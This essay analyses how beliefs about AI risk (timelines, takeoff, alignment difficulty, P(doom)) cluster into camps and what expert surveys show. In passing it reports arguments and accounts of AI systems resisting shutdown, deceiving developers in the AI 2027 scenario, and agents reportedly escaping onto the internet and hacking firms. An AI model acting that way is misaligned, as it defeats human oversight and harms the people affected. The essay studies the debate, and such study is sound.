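# How beliefs about AI risk cluster into worldviews

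## The questions at issue and what it means for answers to cluster

Researchers and public figures disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and their probability estimates span almost the whole range from zero to one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People this far apart also tend to disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve afterwards, whether engineers can control it, and whether governments and companies would react in time. Field's own survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of opinion.

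Answers may cluster for good reasons. Some of these questions bear on each other, so a person who changes her mind about one ought to reconsider the related ones. But people also pick up opinions from colleagues and friends, and from habits of thought that have little to do with AI.

### The main cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. A question can be a crux for one side and hardly matter to the other. Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, treats recursive self-improvement (AI that does the research needed to build better AI) as a crux. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they barely discuss it because they think the main bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves,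 where better technical design would not remove them. Despite such differences, four questions recur.

One question is when AI of a stated level will exist. A forecast of this is called a timeline. Field asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone who uses the term for a system that can do most office work will probably name an earlier year than someone who uses Field's definition, but the two may not disagree.

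Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, describes it as the length of time between "clearly infrahuman" and "vastly superhuman" performance on important tasks such as AI research. If this takes ten years, people have time to find faults in systems that are only somewhat more capable than they are, but if it takes a few weeks, they have very little time to correct anything.

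Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. LeCun and Yampolskiy hold opposite views on this too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On their reading, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. LeCun expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep pace with threats, with personal AI assistants, for instance, blocking manipulative messages much as spam filters do.

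The remaining question is how competent institutions are. The forum thread *list your ai x risk cruxes* includes both whether the world could agree to pause AI development given a clear enough signal of danger and how likely such a signal is to come in time. These are separate questions, because a person can trust governments to act on a warning and still doubt that there will be one.

The answers to these questions feed into P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to superhuman AI arriving this century, a 50% chance to its being misaligned if it arrives, and a 50% chance to institutions failing to contain it if it is misaligned. Multiplying these gives a P(doom) of 20%. Someone else answers 50%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.5%. No single answer differs by more than a factor of five, but because all three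 differ in the same direction, the results differ by a factor of forty. Clustering therefore widens the gap between people's final estimates. Takeoff speed is not a separate factor in this calculation, but it affects the two conditional probabilities.

Few people seem to work out their P(doom) so explicitly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each estimate as a subjective assessment of timelines, alignment difficulty, governance and possible failure modes, made without a standard method. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components and reports no known expert estimates for any of them. Still, if people derive P(doom) from the cruxes, it will correlate with them more or less by construction, so the correlations that need explaining are those among the cruxes themselves.

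P(doom) figures also need a definition of "doom", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Some of that gap may be real disagreement, and some may arise because the Metaculus question leaves out futures in which people survive but have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a single probability is informative only when its time horizon, its assumptions and the outcome it covers are clear.

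### Correlation and packages

Answers to two questions correlate when knowing a person's answer to one helps predict their answer to the other. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Converse (1964) called this predictability "constraint" and treated it as a matter of degree.

Suppose 100 people answer four yes/no questions: whether AGI will arrive within ten years, whether takeoff will be fast, whether alignment is hard, and whether institutions will fail to cope. There are sixteen possible combinations of answers. If half the people say yes to each question and the answers are unrelated, about six people should hold each combination. Now suppose instead that 36 people say yes to all four questions, 36 say no to all four, and two hold each of the other fourteen combinations. Half still say yes to each question, but 42 of the 50 who expect AGI within ten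 years also think alignment is hard. Using people's answers about AGI timing to guess their answers about alignment would therefore be right 84% of the time rather than 50%. The usual summary of such a relationship is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (answers always opposed) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (answers always matched). For any two of these questions, it is 0.68.

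In this example, 72 of the 100 people hold one of two combinations of answers. Each combination is a package, meaning a set of answers to several cruxes that people hold together more often than they would by chance.

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Joshi cites a survey of 406 online participants about American politics. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans. That is about as strong as the correlation between height and weight among male college students.

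The definition includes the words "than chance would produce" because a combination of answers can be common even when the answers are unrelated. If 90% of people say yes to each of four unrelated questions, about 66% will say yes to all four. Clusters can also be weak. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* counts opinions as clustered when the all-yes and all-no sets are each more common than any particular mixed set, which can be true even when most people hold mixed views. For example, if 15 people hold each uniform set of answers to four questions and five hold each of the fourteen mixed sets, 70 of the 100 people hold mixed views, and the correlation between answers to any two questions is only 0.2.

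### Forecasts, value judgements and policy preferences

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish three kinds of opinion: forecasts of what will happen, value judgements about how good or bad an outcome would be or who owes what to whom, and policy preferences about what somebody should do. A person can expect AGI by 2030 and wish that nobody would ever build it. Field's survey shows how easily these kinds of opinion are confused. Respondents to its "timelines" item chose when we *should* build AGI, from never to as fast as possible, which is a preference, as Field acknowledges with the phrase "desired timelines".

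A formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps to keep the first two apart. If losses occur only when some event E happens, the expected loss is

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it occurs. The first factor is a forecast. The second depends partly on values, since somebody has to decide what counts as a loss and how much. Two people may agree on a 5% chance of extinction while one counts the deaths of everyone alive and the other adds all the generations that would have followed. They could then reasonably support very different policies, and they might differ again over whether a given policy would work or what it would cost.

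Not much of the dispute is about values, if the podcast analysis is a fair guide. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that do not derive from some other disagreement. Of these, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, values accounted for about a third. This evidence has limits. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Podcast guests are also an unusual group. Even so, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and disagree about whether it is a realistic prospect.

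Other questions about AI depend on norms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, participants disagreed about who is responsible for certain harms. More data would not settle whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for what its customers' AI agents do to each other. The same experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, which is a disagreement about the future.

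The distinction between forecasts and policy preferences matters for any measurement of clustering. Someone who expects a catastrophe will usually want slower development, so ordinary practical reasoning would produce a correlation between the two. That correlation is little evidence of whether people's forecasts correlate with one another. Some positions deliberately combine forecast and preference. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, describe their own view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

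### Where a correlation can come from

Two beliefs can correlate for at least five reasons:

- One belief implies the other, or makes it more probable.
- The same evidence bears on both.
- A single disposition drives both.
- People sort into communities and take over the opinions they find there.
- The measurement is flawed.

Warranted correlation is the part of the correlation between answers that logical links and shared evidence justify, and excess correlation is the rest.

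One belief rarely strictly implies another. Converse's example of strict implication is a government budget, where nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better balance all at once. More often, an answer to one crux only makes certain answers to another more likely. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Yampolskiy and found that four of the pair's disagreements, several of them about control, would disappear if the two could agree on whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

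Suppose everyone accepts that alignment has a 70% chance of proving hard if takeoff is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. People who are sure of a fast takeoff should then say 70%, and people who are sure of a slow one should say 40%, so a gap of 30 points is warranted by their disagreement about takeoff. If a survey finds that the two groups say 90% and 10%, the gap is 80 points, an excess of 50 points. In practice people also disagree about the conditional probabilities, which makes the warranted part much harder to estimate.

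Answers can also correlate because they rest on shared evidence. Proof that AI systems were greatly speeding up AI research would be a reason to expect both shorter timelines and a faster takeoff. People who had seen and trusted it would change their answers to both questions, while everyone else would keep theirs. Hedden counts two beliefs as unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, setting aside evidence about who believes what. A warranted correlation does not make the beliefs true. Joshi imagines an engineer who plans a moon landing with the wrong value for lunar gravity. Her calculations are all wrong, but the correlation between them is warranted because they all depend on that value.

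A latent disposition is an unmeasured trait or habit of thought that shifts a person's answers to many questions at once. Someone who distrusts any forecast without a track record may doubt short timelines, fast takeoff and a high P(doom), even though doubting one gives her no reason to doubt the others. Even if the habit is sensible, the correlation it produces is excess, because it reflects something about the forecaster and not a connection between the questions. Such habits are hard to tell apart from general beliefs that do support the specific ones. Converse describes "crowning postures", broad premises about people or society that bind together many narrower opinions. The view that AI is an artifact its makers can anticipate, or the opposing view that it is a process that exceeds their foresight, could be such a posture or a substantive claim that bears on several cruxes.

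Sorting is the process by which people join, stay in or leave communities according to their beliefs. It does not by itself change what anyone thinks, but it makes beliefs more correlated across the wider population when newcomers adopt the rest of the community's beliefs. Converse argued that opinions spread in packages and that people readily learn which opinions go together without learning why. The contents of a package can be surprising. The Shakers dressed plainly and withdrew from worldly affairs like other retiring sects, but they prized new technology, which might have surprised a visitor who knew the Amish. Their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. Jobs can also affect which beliefs go together, since a position brings both interests and information.

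Excess correlation can arise without anyone reasoning badly. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén considers a person who thinks a critic is wrong about one topic. This gives her some reason to doubt the critic's evidence or reasoning more generally, so she gives the critic's claims about an unrelated topic less weight than an ally's. When many people do this, opinions on the two topics become correlated. Dellsén argues that each person may be acting rationally. The correlation is still excess because neither topic has become evidence about the other, so excess correlation alone does not show that people are irrational.

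Finally, flaws in measurement can produce a correlation that doesn't exist in people's beliefs. Two of Field's statements, that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" and that technical researchers "should be concerned" about them, measure nearly the same thing. Yes/no questions can also exaggerate a modest link. In the takeoff example, if a survey asks whether alignment will probably be hard and people follow the agreed probabilities exactly, everyone with one view of takeoff will say yes (70%) and everyone with the other will say no (40%). Their answers will then correlate perfectly with their views of takeoff.

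People's opinions can also be less correlated than logic requires. Converse reported that Americans who favored more government welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. People do not automatically notice how their opinions bear on each other, so loosely connected views are not necessarily carefully considered.

The central question is whether beliefs about AI risk cluster more tightly than the connections between them warrant, and what follows if they do. Narayanan and Kapoor offer support for both answers. They warn that mixing parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and they accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly. But they also say that their arguments about the economy barely overlap with their arguments about safety, so a reader can coherently accept one set without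 the other. A person who holds every belief in a worldview may simply be consistent if those beliefs depend on each other. If the beliefs can easily be held separately, finding them all together may be a warning sign (a heuristic called suspicious convergence), and ten experts who share them may provide much less information than ten independent opinions.

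## The main worldviews, from expected catastrophe to normal technology

Six camps produce most of the published argument about AI risk. Their members usually explain why one of their beliefs leads to the next, and readers need those explanations to judge whether there are good reasons to hold the beliefs together.

### Catastrophe by default

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that spent two decades on technical alignment research. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in every field) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's.

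MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning in four steps. First, AI will not stop at human level, because computers are faster than brains and developers can add more hardware. Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. Second, a system that can finish long and difficult tasks must keep pursuing its aim when plans fail, which also gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Third, its aims will probably be wrong, because training rewards outward behavior and gives developers little control over what a system ends up pursuing. Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong aims would compete with people for resources and win.

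Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are closely linked in this worldview. Engineers normally learn from failures, but MIRI thinks the behavior of a system with no real chance to seize power is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one. The first real test would therefore come when a system could seize power, and a failure then might leave no chance to try again. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would help, because too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

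MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. For a four-step argument to reach 90%, each step needs an average probability of about 97%, given the steps before it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the book leaves several of these questions open, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Soares has an argument for a halt that would also work for someone whose P(doom) was 20%. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he says, but the sensible course is to stop it before debating the exact odds.

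This camp is vaguer about timelines than its reputation suggests. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out superhuman AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, gives no date, and notes that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about atomic weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first test was six years off. However, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that Soares puts the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 50%. Since that would require extremely capable AI, he must also think such AI is more likely than not within ten years.

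The camp's remedy is a worldwide halt. Soares told Exame that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring, and that an agreement between those two countries would be enough. The camp has little faith in AI companies, but its plan depends on governments being able to negotiate and enforce a ban. The camp has not softened its position in the past year. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies that summer, and Soares takes such incidents as signs of the problem he describes.

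### Fast and dangerous, but perhaps steerable

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation helps build a more capable one, until the staff find evidence that their best system is deceiving them. In one ending, the company continues at full speed and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read and keeps control of them.

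Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an "AI 2027 worldview" in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to a range of risks, especially from handing power to AI systems. Automated research links beliefs in short timelines, a fast takeoff and hard alignment, though the automated researchers could also work on safety. The two pessimistic camps differ most clearly on whether to rely on them for that work. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a stronger system, while many safety researchers at the AI companies see it as one of the more promising plans.

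The dates are less firm than the scenario's title implies. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo writes that his group always said its forecasts would move in both directions. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of its arriving after 2195.

The camp's members agree more about the mechanism than about the level of risk. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, well above the figures the heads of the large AI companies have mentioned. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, a position between a full halt and full speed. Pacing makes sense if extra time would let researchers solve problems they can already work on, but much less if those problems need several generations of research, which MIRI considers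 quite possible.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, one that may transform society but at a speed that depends on people and organizations. They treat inventing methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate steps. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and workflows around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, even if the methods improve quickly.

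Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their other answers on slow adoption. If companies introduce AI gradually, and most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, they can find faults before much depends on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because more of their work will become supervising AI, helped by ordinary engineering tools such as audits and fail-safes. They think making a model itself safe has limited value. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put more of the defenses in places like email filters. They favor policies that build resilience, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because this would concentrate power. They decline to give a P(doom) because they consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy.

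The speed of adoption is therefore the claim to test. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most of whom expected very short timelines, had forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly close. But they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because revenue measures what customers pay and not how far they have reorganized their work. It does suggest that commercial demand has not been slow, since even this group underestimated revenue by almost half.

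### Critics of present harms

Other critics object to the debate itself. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" largely as a marketing label for various kinds of automation. In their view, language models produce plausible text without understanding it, so predictions of superintelligence have no sound basis. They think promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. They also argue that employers and public agencies that use these products to replace workers or to decide who gets a loan should answer for the results.

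Bender and Hanna reject the question of timelines, so they have no timeline rather than a long one. The harms they care about are well documented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and places such harms on a scale of severity that also includes human extinction. But these incidents are not evidence against future catastrophe. Bender and Hanna connect their concern about current harms to their rejection of timelines by claiming that today's systems are not on a path to anything much more capable and that warnings about the future draw attention away from the present.

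### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI companies to build faster and governments to interfere less. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, according to Exame. If both are right, any delay does harm without preventing a catastrophe.

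But people can support the same policy with a higher P(doom), for example because they think a slowdown at home would only give the lead to a more reckless rival. Accelerationists don't need to expect short timelines either. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and Epoch AI notes that he has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. He and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores would show. So members of this camp share a policy and an optimistic view of the technology, but they differ widely on when and how fast it will advance.

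### Skeptics of current methods

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company that works on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He argues that language models cannot plan reliably because they lack a good model of their actions' effects, and that making them larger will not fix this. This leads him to a low estimate of the risk. Nobody has yet designed the systems that will reach human level, so he thinks it is premature to call them uncontrollable. He expects engineers to build limits on behavior into the design and improve them step by step. MIRI would reject that last expectation because it thinks trial and error fails when one error can be fatal.

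People can share LeCun's doubts about current methods, the first part of his argument, without accepting the rest. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI itself does not claim to know whether current architectures can reach superhuman AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been as critical of language models as LeCun has, yet he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, which LeCun refused to sign. Someone who doubts current methods can also expect fairly short timelines, because a better method could appear soon.

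### The camps side by side

A dash means that a camp takes no common position or rejects the question.

| Camp | Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment difficulty | Institutions | P(doom) | Preferred policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by default | No date; probably within two decades | Fast | Far beyond current methods | Companies will fail; governments could still agree on a ban | Extinction above 90% without an aggressive response | Worldwide halt |
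| Fast but steerable | Often around 2030, with wide ranges | Fast, through automated AI research | Hard, perhaps solvable in time | Racing could defeat them | Roughly 10–70%, with varying definitions | Pacing and outside oversight |
| Normal technology | Decades for large economic effects | Gradual | Manageable with ordinary controls | Able to adapt | — | Resilience |
| Present harms | — | — | — | Companies escape accountability | — | Regulation and workers' rights |
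| Accelerationists | — | — | Manageable | Regulation does more harm than good | Near zero for the most outspoken | Build faster |
| Skeptics of current methods | Needs new methods | Gradual | Solvable through design | Countermeasures keep pace | Near zero for LeCun | Open research; regulate uses |

Present-harm critics mostly don't give answers on timelines and alignment, so nobody can say whether their views on the two correlate. Much of the apparent order in the debate comes from the first three rows.

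### How commentators draw the lines

Commentators create most typologies of this debate by grouping prominent authors based on their writing. Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", which Field gives as examples of how tribal the online debate has become, then lead people to assume answers that those authors never gave. When a commentator fills a gap with an answer that fits the label, the beliefs in a worldview seem more closely linked than they are. For example, Longterm Wiki's *AI Doomer Worldview* names Yudkowsky and MIRI as proponents of a view that includes AGI within 10–15 years, and the EA Crux Project, another unsigned wiki, attributes a median AGI forecast of 2027–2030 to MIRI. MIRI's own account gives neither figure.

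Relying on prominent authors has a similar effect, even when the commentator quotes them correctly. Someone who writes a book or a manifesto has usually spent months making their beliefs fit together, while a typical engineer or civil servant may hold some beliefs from one worldview and some from another. Interviews avoid some of this problem but depend on who agrees to talk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people across the safety field, was designed to cover a range of opinions but includes nobody from MIRI, because none of the staff members its author approached was available. Fewer typologies start from data. One that does is Field's, which divides experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

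The groupings also depend on the question used to sort people. Sorting by P(doom) puts Kokotajlo with Soares and LeCun with Huang, but leaves out Narayanan, Kapoor, Bender and Hanna, who give no number. Sorting by timeline puts Erdil, who wants to automate the economy, with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect that to be slow and want society to prepare for the problems. Yudkowsky, Soares and the protest group PauseAI are hard to place by timeline. PauseAI warns in *Timelines to AGI* that prediction is very difficult, but that dangerous models could be very close.

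People's policy positions are an unreliable guide to their worldviews. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the pacing proposed by company leaders would do nothing about the threat, and that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence will help. He runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. He notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition. Their signatures are very weak evidence of what either of them thinks about takeoff speed. Some of the company staff who want only a slower pace are also about as afraid of extinction as the people who want a ban.

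Critics of one camp do not necessarily share a worldview. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the founders of Mechanize among the critics of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, along with Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, two philosophers who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

### The safety field on closer view

People who work on AI safety don't all share one worldview, though outsiders often treat them as a single camp. The organizers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk surveyed their guests, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. A reader commenting on the results objected that the guests came mainly from one cluster, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organizers replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk.

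Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, answered that this missed the point, because several other groups also say they care about existential risk. He named five:

- MIRI and those who share its views.
- Pause AI and its supporters.
- Academic machine-learning researchers.
- People who study multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, meaning the risks that arise from interactions among AI systems, people and institutions. Ngo placed himself here and called the group not very well defined.
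- Anthropic's circle, which he described as more favorable to racing, though he did not claim that it had a coherent worldview.

These five are in addition to the group most of the guests came from, which centers on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) and on shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. One attendee thought about two and a half of Ngo's five were decently represented. Ngo cared more about whether the organizers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI's group.

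This is one insider's list, written quickly in a comment and not based on a survey. It separates people whom a count by P(doom) might group together. MIRI and Anthropic's circle both include people who think AI could kill everyone, but MIRI wants all such projects to stop, while Anthropic is building the technology. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, describes a related split between MIRI and incrementalists, who prefer moderate demands. Each side believes its position is true and also thinks its message is better public relations, although these are different questions.

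Ngo also uses different criteria to define the groups. One centers on a research institute, another on a policy demand, and others on an academic discipline, a research topic and an employer. A professor who studies multi-agent risks and marches with Pause AI would belong to three of them. Members of some groups may share a package of beliefs, while others may just work together and read the same things.

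## What surveys show about which beliefs go together

To find out whether certain beliefs about AI go together, researchers have to compare the same people's answers to several questions. Most surveys of AI experts report results one question at a time. The same medians could come from a population split into two distinct camps or from one where every combination of views is equally common.

Five studies offer some evidence, though their questions and respondents differed. Beliefs about whether people can control AI tend to go together with beliefs about how dangerous it is. People's AI timelines are less closely tied to how much danger they expect than the writings of the main camps suggest.

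### Control and danger

Of the five surveys, Field's looked most directly for clusters. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) replied, and two-thirds of them were academics. The questions came from 42 interviews in which another researcher had presented AI experts with arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the experts' objections and turned the nine main ones into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

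Field then calculated the correlations between answers and drew them as a network. Each belief is a point, and a line joins two points if their correlation is at least 0.25 and its p-value is below 0.05 (unrelated answers would produce a correlation at least that strong less than one time in twenty). The second condition adds little, because in a sample of 111 any correlation above about 0.19 meets it. A correlation of 0.25 is modest and means that one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, so two beliefs joined by a line may be only weakly related.

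| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Place in the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | "Controllable tool" |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | "Controllable tool" |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | "Controllable tool" |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | "Uncontrollable agent" |
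| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | "Uncontrollable agent" |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Not drawn |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | Not drawn |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Not drawn |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Not drawn |

The network also includes a point for how soon respondents would like somebody to build AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. Field reports that the link between this preference and the perceived seriousness of the risk is among the strongest in the data. But because this item measures a preference, the link is only weak evidence about whether people's forecasts go together.

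Field did not ask respondents when they expect AGI to arrive. The closest item is the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which Field calls highly correlated with other beliefs. Responses to this statement depend on people's priorities as well as their timelines. Two people who expect AGI in 2060 could answer differently if one thinks safety research needs thirty years and the other thinks it needs five.

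The statement about moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for their own sake) correlates only minimally with the rest. If respondents had answered according to how impressed they were by AI, those who expected it to develop its own drives should also have been more willing to grant it moral status. The cluster therefore seems to be specifically about control and danger.

Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but the network shows two clusters of statements, which may not correspond to two groups of people. The rule for drawing lines, as written, connects only statements that correlate positively. Opposing statements, such as "risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned", would correlate negatively, so no line would connect them. If experts varied along a single scale from unconcerned to very concerned, the network would therefore show two clusters,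 one for each end, even if most experts were somewhere in the middle.

Among respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought both that AIs will be tools without goals and that researchers should be concerned. These beliefs are compatible, since a person can think, for example, that the public debate exaggerates a risk and that engineers should still work on it.

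Field also asked respondents to read one of four short texts and then rate the statements again. The texts ranged from an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, to a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are coherent and robust, but it is weak evidence, because a few minutes of reading might also fail to change an opinion that isn't part of a worldview.

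### Dates and P(doom)

The most direct figure for timelines and P(doom) comes from the Summit on Existential Security, the February 2026 gathering whose guest list drew objections for being too narrow. The organizers asked guests for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

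Fifty-nine guests agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their median P(doom) was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Their median year for AGI was 2033, and about half of them named a year between 2031 and 2036.

Guests who gave earlier AGI dates tended to give a higher P(doom), with a correlation of −0.25 between the two answers. A guest whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would tend to have a P(doom) about six percentage points higher, which is small compared with the estimates' standard deviation of 24 points. With only 59 people, a correlation of this size is hard to distinguish from no relationship. It is also much weaker than the 0.44 correlation that Joshi cites between Americans' views on the minimum wage and the police.

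Guests who expected AGI at different times disagreed more clearly about how to allocate resources. The organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, which was surprising for a group this worried. Guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into this problem, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer and accounted for almost all of the negative average.

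Guests with later dates may have thought that the field had time to grow, or that other problems were more neglected. The whole group gave +0.78 to the risk of people using AI to seize power. One reader pointed out that the question was also ambiguous. Some guests may have thought they were dividing a fixed sum, which would require a negative score for something, while others may have wanted more of everything.

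An older study compares two groups that were further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them and revised them. They earned rewards for being accurate and for writing arguments that made others more accurate.

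The two groups disagreed on most questions, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they disagreed most about AI. But the size of the gap depended on the question. The last column of the table below compares odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), because a forecast already at 75% can't rise by more than a third.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
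| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 2.3 |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 3.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 4.8 |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought AGI would probably exist by the end of the century, but the experts' extinction forecast was about eight times higher, at 3% compared with 0.38%. Timelines can explain only part of that gap. Suppose the experts had adopted the superforecasters' timelines but kept their own view of how dangerous AGI is. If their extinction forecast fell in proportion to the chance of AGI by 2100, it would drop to about 2.6%. Using the chance of AGI by 2050 instead would bring it to about 1.3%, still more than three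 times the superforecasters' figure.

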